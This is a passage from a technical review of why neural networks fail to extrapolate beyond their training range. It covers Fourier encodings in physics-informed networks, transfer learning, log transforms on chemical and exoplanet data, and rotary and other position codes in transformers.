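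There is good evidence that shifts and failures go together in these equations, but the measure of shift ignores how fast a solution fades, because it rescales the amplitudes at each time. Yet when Fesser and colleagues replaced e^(−t) with e^(−Mt), a larger M raised the extrapolation error. A simple calculation shows why. If a network continued each function along its tangent from t = 0.5, its relative error at t = 1 would be 18% for e^(−t) and 324% for e^(−3t).

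Spectral shift also does not capture movement. The spatial Fourier amplitudes of the wave sin(x − 20t) never change, so its spectral shift is zero. But at any fixed x the wave is a sine in time, which a tanh network given raw t cannot extrapolate. All the solutions with zero spectral shift that extrapolated well were fixed patterns that faded, so a travelling wave would be a useful test of the explanation.

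### Fourier encodings on Burgers' equation

Fesser and colleagues also tried multi-scale Fourier networks, which use several random Fourier encodings with different frequency spreads. The table gives these networks' errors on Burgers' equation. The last column is the average size of the residual outside the training range.

| Frequency spreads | Error inside the range | Error outside the range | Residual outside |
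|---|---|---|---|
| No encoding | 0.0031 | 0.526 | 1.20 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.0026 | 0.771 | 1.64 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.0034 | 0.561 | 1.72 |
| 1 and 15 | 0.0272 | 0.538 | 2.09 |
| 1, 5 and 10 | 0.0156 | 0.799 | 2.22 |

None of the four encodings reduced the extrapolation error. Two raised it by about half, and the other two left it about the same. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, and other runs on Burgers' equation varied by 0.14, so the small differences mean little.

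Such encodings need not help a network extrapolate in time. The solution can be written as a sum of waves in space, u(x, t) = Σ c_k(t) sin kπx. Encoding x supplies the waves and makes a sharp jump easier to fit, but extrapolating in time means continuing the amplitudes c_k(t), and the encoding of x carries no information about them. Encoding t with random frequencies does not help either. With a frequency spread of 1, the encodings of t = 0.5 and t = 1 have an expected similarity below 1%, and with a spread of 5 the similarity falls that low after only 0.1 units of time. Predictions then drift towards a constant instead of following the solution.

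The plain network's residual was 0.008 inside the training range and 1.20 outside, so a PINN user can detect this failure without knowing the true solution. In ordinary regression, detecting it requires new measurements.

### Learning from related equations

Fesser and colleagues propose transfer learning as a remedy. They trained a network on Burgers' equation with three different viscosities. They then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on a fourth viscosity, using only times up to 0.5.

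| Pretraining | Burgers | Schrödinger, real part | Schrödinger, imaginary part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.944 | 4.276 |
| Related equations, t up to 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.630 | 2.963 |
| Related equations, t up to 1 | 0.072 | 0.423 | 2.074 |

Pretraining reportedly cut the error on Burgers' equation by 51% when it stopped at time 0.5 and by 82% when it continued to time 1. In the second case, the pretrained layers had already fitted related solutions at the test times, and the new viscosity lay between two of the old ones, so the network mostly had to interpolate between equations rather than extrapolate in time. The 51% reduction is a fairer measure of how much transfer learning helps when neither pretraining nor training covers the later times.

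Both kinds of pretraining raised the average loss inside the training range more than tenfold. On the diffusion and Beltrami problems, where the plain network already extrapolated well, transfer learning did not consistently help. On the imaginary part of the Schrödinger solution, even the best result had twice the error of always predicting zero.

The Schrödinger case also shows a difficulty for Fourier encodings of time. The magnitude of the exact solution for this starting state repeats every π/2, and the second half of each cycle mirrors the first. Training stopped at π/4, so even with an encoding of exactly this period, the network would have seen no examples from the second half of the cycle.

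In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) retrain a network's last layer on the same equation at later times. They first train on times up to 0.5, then retrain on the 80 points between 0.5 and 0.8 with the largest residuals, and test between 0.8 and 1. With tanh activations throughout, retraining lowered the error from 0.20 to 0.17 on Allen–Cahn, from 0.15 to 0.13 on the Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves, and from 0.09 to 0.08 on Burgers'. A better activation in the last layer reduced the error further. These errors are not comparable with those of Fesser and colleagues, because the test range is shorter and the true solution between 0.5 and 0.8 determined when the initial training stopped.

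They also tested the Snake activation with a = 1, x + sin²x, in the last layer. Before retraining, it did better than tanh on the water waves (0.12 against 0.15) and slightly better on Burgers' equation, but worse on Allen–Cahn (0.23 against 0.20). A periodic activation in one layer therefore gives no general advantage on such equations.

### Space is often periodic and time usually is not

Recent work on PINNs often applies a periodic encoding to space and leaves time as a raw number. *An Optimisation Framework for the Well-Conditioned Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) does this for Burgers' equation on x from −1 to 1, where the solution must match at the two ends. The network receives (cos πx, sin πx, t) instead of (x, t). Both ends have the same encoding, so the output and all its derivatives in x match there, and the loss no longer needs a boundary term. The encoding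 builds in the solution's known periodicity in space but does not help the network predict later times.

*Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) warns that encoding time in the same way would make the solution artificially periodic, so a solution that should fade would return to its earlier strength in every new period.

Blood flow is an exception because the heart beats regularly. In *Fast and Accurate Inverse Blood Flow Modeling from Minimal Cuff-Pressure Data* (2026), the network receives sines and cosines of time at whole multiples of the heart rate. A conventional solver may have to simulate several beats before its solution settles into a repeating cycle, but this network's prediction is the same for every beat, which is correct as long as the heart rate and the vessels stay the same.

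*Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions* (2026) tests a one-dimensional heat equation whose solution decays without repeating. The network extrapolated well with a time factor of the form e^(−λt), which matches this decay. Adding two more adjustable parameters, one of them a frequency, raised the extrapolation error at intermediate times. With these parameters, the optimiser could fit the training data with a curve that was not a pure exponential, and that curve later separated from the true solution. A standard PINN's error grew steadily with time.

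Another approach removes time from the network's inputs. Bizzi, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Spectral Architectures for Causal Physics-Informed Networks*, write the solution as a sum of Fourier waves in space and train a network to predict how fast the amplitudes change, given their current values. A numerical solver then moves the amplitudes forward step by step. The network therefore never receives an unfamiliar time as input, but the amplitudes can still reach values outside the range it was trained on.

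Researchers trained several networks on a two-dimensional Burgers' equation up to t = 1 and tested them up to t = 2. Their own network beat all the others outside the training range, including one whose first layer consists of sines. A network called QRes came close inside the range, with an error of 0.073 against 0.051, but diverged quickly outside it. The researchers credit their network's step-by-step structure. The equation probably helped too, because friction makes the flow die down, so later states are often weaker than those in training. They also started their network near the solution of a simpler linear equation, and they report that the method is much less effective without this.

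Neither a step-by-step design nor a Fourier representation of space guarantees stable predictions over long times. *Stable Long-Horizon PDE Forecasting via Latent Structured Spectral Propagators* (2026) trained models on 50 prediction steps and tested them on steps 51 to 90. On one demanding benchmark, errors grew severely in three existing models, including the Fourier neural operator, which transforms a field into its spatial frequencies and adjusts their amplitudes.

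### Reactions and planets

Many scientific relationships have no period at all, and the useful transformation is then something other than a Fourier encoding. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reaction between two substances with concentrations x₁ and x₂. Each concentration changes at the rate

$$\dot x_i = F - Bx_i - Rx_ix_j,$$

where F = 0.5 is the inflow, B = 0.1 the outflow rate and R = 1 the reaction rate. The models had to predict the rate from the concentrations. They trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, which cover 16% of the test square from 0 to 2.

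An MLP trained on the raw concentrations had an error of 0.5% inside the training range and 24.4% outside. Linear regression on the inputs 1, x_i and x_i x_j had an error of 0.0% both inside and outside the range and recovered F, B and R. This was guaranteed because the data had no noise and the rate is a weighted sum of those three inputs.

An MLP that received the same three inputs still had an error of 16.9% outside the training range. The product x₁x₂ runs from 0.16 to 1.44 in training but reaches 4 in the test, so the transformed inputs also leave their training range. At x₁ = x₂ = 2 the true rate is −3.7, while no rate in the training range is below −1.06. The linear model continues along the right plane, but the MLP departs from it because its tanh units eventually level off.

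Real planets gave the same pattern. Kepler's third law relates a planet's period T to its average distance a from its star and the star's mass M. In logarithms, it is a straight-line relationship:

$$\log T = \tfrac32\log a - \tfrac12\log M + \text{constant}.$$

Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 planets from NASA's Exoplanet Archive that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, and tested on 481 planets that orbit farther out, at up to 40 times that distance.

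| Inputs | Model | Error inside the range | Error outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, M | MLP | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| log a, M | Linear regression | 7.6% | 14.1% |
| log a, M | SINDy | 5.3% | above 9,999% |
| log a, log M | Linear regression | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| log a, log M | SINDy | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| log a, log M | MLP | 4.4% | 60.9% |

When both inputs were given as logarithms, linear regression found exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to the law's 1.5 and −0.5. The MLP fitted the training planets almost as well from the same inputs but was 16 times worse on the distant ones. SINDy, which fits a sparse polynomial, did best with both logarithms. When the mass was left as a raw number, SINDy's error was only 5.3% inside the training range, but it failed badly outside it.

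The small errors are weaker evidence about nature than they seem, because astronomers usually measure a planet's period and then compute its distance from Kepler's law. Many of the catalogue's entries therefore obey the law by construction. This doesn't affect the comparison between models, which all received the same data.

The choice of model matters so much here for the same reason as in the test on x². Logarithms do not bring distant inputs back into the training range, so the model after the encoding still has to extrapolate. The MLPs in these tests used tanh. A ReLU network might have done better, since Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks extrapolate linear targets well.

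A non-periodic transformation can bring test inputs back among the training inputs. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image classifier to find tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals, then tested it on tissue from a fourth, whose stains looked different. The probability that it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one was 0.998 for the three familiar hospitals and 0.754 for the new one. Guessing would give 0.5.

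They then used a model of how dyes absorb light to redraw every image with the same stain colours. This raised the share of the new hospital's images within the main range of training colours from 29% to 95%, and an ordinary flexible network's score on that hospital rose to 0.984. Applying the same random colour change to every image lowered the score to 0.631. Rescaling each image's colour channels to the same mean and spread, which requires no knowledge of dyes, worked as well as the physical model, with a score of 0.987.

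## Tests on sequence models and pretrained models

A sequence longer than any in training is an out-of-range input because its last positions are new. If a language model is trained on texts of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), its training range is positions 0 to 511. Position 1,000 is outside that range, just as x = 3 is outside [−1, 1].

Attention, the central operation in a transformer, compares tokens by content. Each token produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, and a token takes in more information from tokens with higher scores. The dot product does not depend on where the tokens are in the sequence, so designers have to supply a position code.

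### Two Fourier encodings of position

The original Transformer of 2017 adds this code to the token at position t:

$$\gamma(t) = \big(\sin\omega_1 t,\ \cos\omega_1 t,\ \dots,\ \sin\omega_m t,\ \cos\omega_m t\big),\qquad \omega_j = 10000^{-(j-1)/m}.$$

This position encoding is a Fourier encoding whose frequencies, in radians per position, fall from 1 to nearly 1/10,000. With only m = 4 frequencies, they are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Over the training positions 0 to 511, the first two waves complete 81 and 8 cycles, the third turns through 293 degrees and the fourth through only 29. Every number in the code stays between −1 and 1 at any position, but the sine of the fourth wave never exceeds 0.49 in training and is 0.84 at position 1,000.

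Most leading language models now use the rotary code (RoPE), according to Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates the j-th pair by the angle ω_j t. A rotation leaves a vector's length unchanged, so scores cannot grow with position. The score between tokens at positions s and t becomes

$$\sum_j \Big[a_j\cos\omega_j(t-s) + b_j\sin\omega_j(t-s)\Big],$$

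where a_j and b_j depend on the content of the two tokens. Position enters only through the distance t − s, as in a stationary kernel. A distance of 600 is still new to a model trained on 512 tokens. Hua, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Position Embedding*, calculated that about 20 of the 64 rotary frequencies in Llama-2-7B do not complete a cycle within its training length of 4,096 tokens.

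Trained models seem to rely most on slow frequencies of this kind. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) use 1 − cos θr to measure how well a frequency θ separates a distance r from distance 0. This value rises until θr reaches π and then falls, so if the relevant tokens lie up to W positions back, the best frequency that stays unambiguous is π/W. They tested this on sequences made of blocks whose tokens share a hidden value. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the average frequency the trained network used was about 3.02 divided by the block length.

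*LeRoPE* (2026) supports the same conclusion for language models with trainable rotary frequencies. In six models with 217 million to 2.5 billion weights, the dominant frequency turned through 2.7 to 3.1 radians over the training length, about half a circle. Removing it from one model raised the loss by 0.76, while removing any other frequency raised the loss by at most 0.07.

A frequency whose angle covers a half circle over the training length works well inside that range but poorly outside it. Between one and two training lengths, the angle passes through the other half of the circle, which never occurred in training. At two training lengths the angle is almost back at zero, so this frequency hardly distinguishes a very distant token from an adjacent one.

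### A label that repeats every P positions

Aguilar and colleagues built a task in which the correct label depends only on position. The model reads a sequence of random tokens and must give one of 256 labels at every position. The label at position t is f(t mod P), where f is a fixed random table, so the labels repeat every P positions. They trained models on 4P positions and tested them on the next 2P, for P = 64, 128, 256 and 512. A random guess is wrong 99.6% of the time.

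They compared a Transformer with two state-space models, Mamba and S4D, which carry a summary of the sequence forward from step to step. The exact code is the pair (sin 2πt/P, cos 2πt/P). The other seven options for encoding position include codes with trainable frequencies, a separate trained vector for every position, and no code. They ran the rotary code only on the Transformer because that code acts on attention. The table gives the error beyond the training length, as the range of averages over the four periods.

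| Position code | Transformer | Mamba | S4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact period | 0.0–0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sinusoidal | 98.4–99.3% | 98.3–99.0% | 97.9–99.4% |
| Sinusoidal, trainable | 59.7–93.0% | 16.9–95.8% | 83.1–96.7% |
| One trainable frequency | 66.4–90.3% | 66.3–83.0% | 5.5–55.3% |
| Four trainable frequencies | 32.9–66.7% | 66.3–99.6% | 7.4–59.6% |
| One trained vector per position | 97.7–99.4% | 96.4–99.5% | 98.4–99.4% |
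| Rotary | 90.3–98.5% | not run | not run |
| None | 98.4–99.5% | 97.9–99.1% | 22.1–82.7% |

The sinusoidal, rotary and per-position codes all reached a training error of 0.0%, so the training error did not indicate any problem. The sinusoidal code did no better than guessing, even though it is as bounded as the exact code. The scoring partly explains this, because a model that is one position out of phase picks an unrelated label from the random table and scores as badly as a model that has learned nothing.

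Like the networks with one learned frequency per input, the codes with trainable frequencies had trouble finding the right frequency. For the Transformer with four frequencies and P = 64, the average error over three runs was 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 47.1. These figures would result if one run had no errors and the other two got everything wrong.

The rotary code did better when trained on more cycles. Its error was 90.3% with 4 cycles and 45.6% with 32 cycles (P = 64 and 2,048 training positions).

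S4D was an exception to the general pattern in two ways. First, with P = 512 and an internal state of 16 numbers, it made no errors without any position code. Its state consists of decaying oscillations, so it can probably keep time by itself. However, still without a code, the error was 81.5% with 64 numbers and 98.9% with 256. Second, even the exact code left an error of 1.9% with 256 numbers. A periodic code does not guarantee periodic output here, because the model's state at position t + P can differ from its state at t.

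A task this artificial can show that a bounded code is not enough, and that a code with the right period works in quite different architectures. But the experimenters supplied the period P, and the label depended on nothing else. Ordinary text has no fixed period, so there is no exact code to supply.

DNA that codes for proteins has a period of three because it consists of three-letter units. Aguilar and colleagues trained small transformers to recognise coding stretches in yeast DNA and tested them on five other organisms. With a sinusoidal position code, the probability of ranking a random coding stretch above a random non-coding one was between 0.445 and 0.824, depending on the organism. A network with both a period-3 wave in its position code and a measure of the period-3 rhythm in its internal signals scored between 0.718 and 0.917. Because it had both additions, the gain may not come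 from the position code. All the stretches had the same length, so the test covered new organisms but not longer sequences.

### Longer texts and longer puzzles

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that the simplest position code, one trained vector per position, has no vectors for positions beyond the training length. Designers therefore turned to codes based on distance. ALiBi (2021) subtracts from each attention score a penalty proportional to the distance between the tokens. In 2023, Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that leaving out the position code gave the best results on longer inputs. A transformer without a code can still compute positions, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

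In 2024, Hua and colleagues proposed a variant of the rotary code that replaces each wave with a Fourier series, the original wave plus weaker waves at other frequencies, because the layers outside attention mix frequencies together. They also set to zero every frequency that does not complete a cycle within the training length. In one test, models with 1.2 billion weights, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, had to find a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text. The rotary model's accuracy dropped to zero at twice the training length, while the variant's stayed stable at all the lengths tested.

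ALiBi's accuracy on that task declined steadily, but its perplexity on long texts was slightly better than the new variant's. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over ten options has a perplexity of 10. Most tokens in ordinary text depend on nearby ones, so a model can score well on perplexity while ignoring distant ones.

A smaller experiment by Hua and colleagues comes closest to testing whether periodic repetition helps. They changed every rotary frequency to the nearest one that completes a whole number of cycles, and trained models with 20 million weights on sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives the loss at three test lengths.

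| Position code | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 5.50 | 6.01 | 7.16 |
| Rotary, whole cycles | 5.72 | 5.86 | 6.67 |
| None | 5.65 | 6.03 | 6.99 |

When each rotation completes a whole number of cycles over the training length, the adjusted rotary code repeats every 512 tokens, so longer texts introduce no new angles. The loss then rose by 0.95 between the shortest and longest texts, compared with 1.66 for the ordinary rotary code. The remaining rise is unsurprising because the adjusted code gives a token 512 places back the same rotation as the current one, even though text does not repeat every 512 tokens. The adjusted code also fitted texts of the training length less well than the ordinary one.

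*Resonance RoPE* (2024) makes a smaller change by rounding each wavelength to a whole number of tokens. Any wave that completes a cycle in training then repeats exactly, so its angles at later positions are not new. However, combinations of angles can still be new, as combinations of binary digits were in the NASA experiments. Waves of 6 and 63 tokens repeat together every 126 tokens, but adding a wave of 628 tokens raises the joint period to 39,564 tokens.

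Transformers can also fail when their position codes are familiar. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens and then tested other delays. The context always held 256 tokens, so every position and every rotary angle had occurred in training. Accuracy still fell at unseen delays, fastest with the rotary code and most slowly with no position code. The models had learned to copy at the training delays, and widening the range of those delays improved the result less than proportionally.

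The rotary code does well when the required distance stays the same. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes a task in which each output repeats the token three places earlier. After training on sequences of at most 16 tokens, the rotary model had perfect accuracy at 48 tokens, while a model with one trained vector per position had 37%. The first 16 positions are a third of a 48-token sequence, so the second model was right roughly at the positions it had been trained on.

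Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, ran the broadest comparison, with nine position codes and three model sizes. They trained on inputs of 8 to 32 items and tested on inputs of up to 256. No code worked best on every task. Sinusoidal codes worked for fetching an item by its position in a list of limited length. Distance-based codes worked for finding what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. Only a model without a position code learned to check brackets nested to any depth, and it did so in one run of five.

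### Stretching the code, or removing it

Position interpolation divides every rotary frequency by α, the ratio of the text's length to the training length. If α = 2, a distance of 2,000 tokens gets the code that a distance of 1,000 had in training. All the angles then fall within the range seen in training, but the model treats the longer text as a stretched version of a shorter one.

Wu and colleagues prove that interpolation preserves each frequency's usefulness if the relevant distances stretch by the same factor. They illustrate the condition with a network trained to fetch the middle one of eight pairs. On sixteen pairs, the unmodified network still attended to the same fixed distance, while the network with interpolation attended to the middle. Either can be right, because the training data fit both finding the middle and looking back a fixed distance. This is the same ambiguity as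 between the sine and its Taylor polynomial, and choosing α = 2 resolves it by assuming that the task is to find the middle.

They argue that natural language, unlike arithmetic, is roughly self-similar, which would explain why interpolation works on language. They tested Llama-2-7B on long strings of separate arithmetic problems with one to five digits. Without interpolation, it did well up to 4,096 tokens and failed on longer inputs. With interpolation, it got some of the longer inputs right, but its accuracy fell at every length, including those inside the training range. At 16,000 tokens, the perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 that uniform guessing among the ten digits would give.

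YaRN, a popular refinement, slows the low frequencies and leaves the high ones nearly unchanged. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found that without further training on long texts, YaRN behaves much like truncating the text to the training length. Perplexity stayed constant, but the model could not retrieve information from further back.

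Wertheimer and colleagues explain why a bounded position code can still fail badly on long inputs. Within the training length, queries and keys form two separate clusters, and most of their dot products are negative. The first token's key is close to zero, so its dot products are near zero and therefore higher than most others. Attention goes to that token by default when no other token is relevant. On longer inputs, further rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap, even though it doesn't change the length of any vector. Irrelevant tokens then get high scores, which reduces the attention on the first token. In one attention head they plotted from Llama-3-8B, which was trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, the clusters were no longer separate at 64,000 tokens.

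Their remedy is to rotate only some of the channels, at high frequencies, and leave the rest without a position code. Gelberg and colleagues remove the code completely after pretraining, then train the model briefly without it at the original length. A model trained with the rotary code for 14,000 steps and without it for 2,000 matched the loss of one that kept the code for all 16,000. It also retrieved information from texts twice as long as those in training. Models that never had a code trained more slowly and ended with a higher loss, so the code seems to help training even though it hinders extrapolation.

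### Frozen models given Fourier columns

With a pretrained model, the user can change the encoding without changing any weights. Aguilar and colleagues did this with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on tables, which receives the training examples as part of its input. On the same sine task they had used to test their MLP, TabPFN's error was 226.2% with the raw input, which was worse than the MLP's, and 0.1% with the columns sin x and cos x.

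TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster, receives a series of past values and continues it. Its error on the same task was only 8.9%, and adding a Fourier column lowered it to 1.0%. However, pretraining had in effect biased it toward waves. When given values of the degree-9 Taylor polynomial, it again predicted something close to the sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

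Logarithms, which are not bounded, did not fix TabPFN's errors in the same way. On the x² task, where the training inputs end at 2, its error was 80.3% with raw numbers and 85.4% with logarithms of both x and y. A model that always predicted 4, the largest true value in the training range, would be off by about 90%. On the exoplanets, taking logarithms of distance and stellar mass reduced TabPFN's error from 70.3% to 27.6%, but linear regression had an error of only 3.8%.

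### Why forecasters fail at long range

Pretrained forecasters often do worse than simple linear or seasonal models over long horizons. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, attribute this to a lack of "structural variability". They classify a function by the simplest differential equation it satisfies. A sine and a cosine satisfy the same equation, so including more of them adds no new kind of behaviour, whereas a formula from physics may combine several kinds.

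Their first proposition applies to models whose building blocks all satisfy one linear differential equation with constant coefficients, whatever the weights. For any such model, some smooth function fits the data yet lies far from everything the model can produce. But a tanh unit satisfies no such equation, so the proposition does not cover the networks it is meant to explain. Under their second proposition, the output of a tanh or sigmoid network approaches a constant exponentially fast outside the training range. Ziyin and colleagues had already proved that the output has this limit, and the proposition adds the rate. It applies to networks that receive time as a raw number. Forecasters such as TimesFM receive past values instead, so it explains at most part of why they fail.

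They also tested a sigmoid network that adds up the outputs of subnetworks of different depths. On a sine, its squared error outside the training range was 0.082, against 1.172 for a standard network. On tanh, its error was higher than the standard network's, at 0.0076 against 0.0018. On electricity data, its advantage shrank from 23% at the shortest horizon to 1% at the longest. The longest horizon is the most important test for an explanation of long-range failure.

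### Numbers inside language models

Language models also develop Fourier encodings that nobody designed. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the internal signal for a number a as a weighted combination of

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these trace a helix, which circles round while it climbs. The form is the same as a Fourier code with the raw coordinate beside it. Under the four periods alone, 7 and 107 have identical codes, and only the linear term separates them.

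The periodic features affect what the models output. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal signals) trained on addition in Llama recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing those features to encode another number also changed the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts, which the probes had not been trained on. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds similar periodic features in different language models. In models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, determines whether such features appear.

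Periodic features alone do not make addition work on longer numbers. A feature with period 10 helps with the last digit of a sum however large the numbers are, but a long number spans several tokens, and the model must line up the digits and pass carries from one token to the next. Altabaa and colleagues found that small transformers learned binary addition only for short inputs, and that no position code they tested made it work on longer ones. Five pretrained language models, answering without intermediate reasoning, also failed as the numbers grew. When allowed to reason, GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, solved most of the other tasks at 128 items but not binary addition.

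Addition becomes easier for transformers when the position code reflects the structure of addition. In 2024 work that Altabaa and colleagues cite, Cho and colleagues gave digits of the same place value the same position number, so the units digits of both numbers and the answer shared one code. Transformers trained this way could add numbers longer than those in training. The researchers had to know this structure in advance, just as the exact period had to be known in the repeating-label task.
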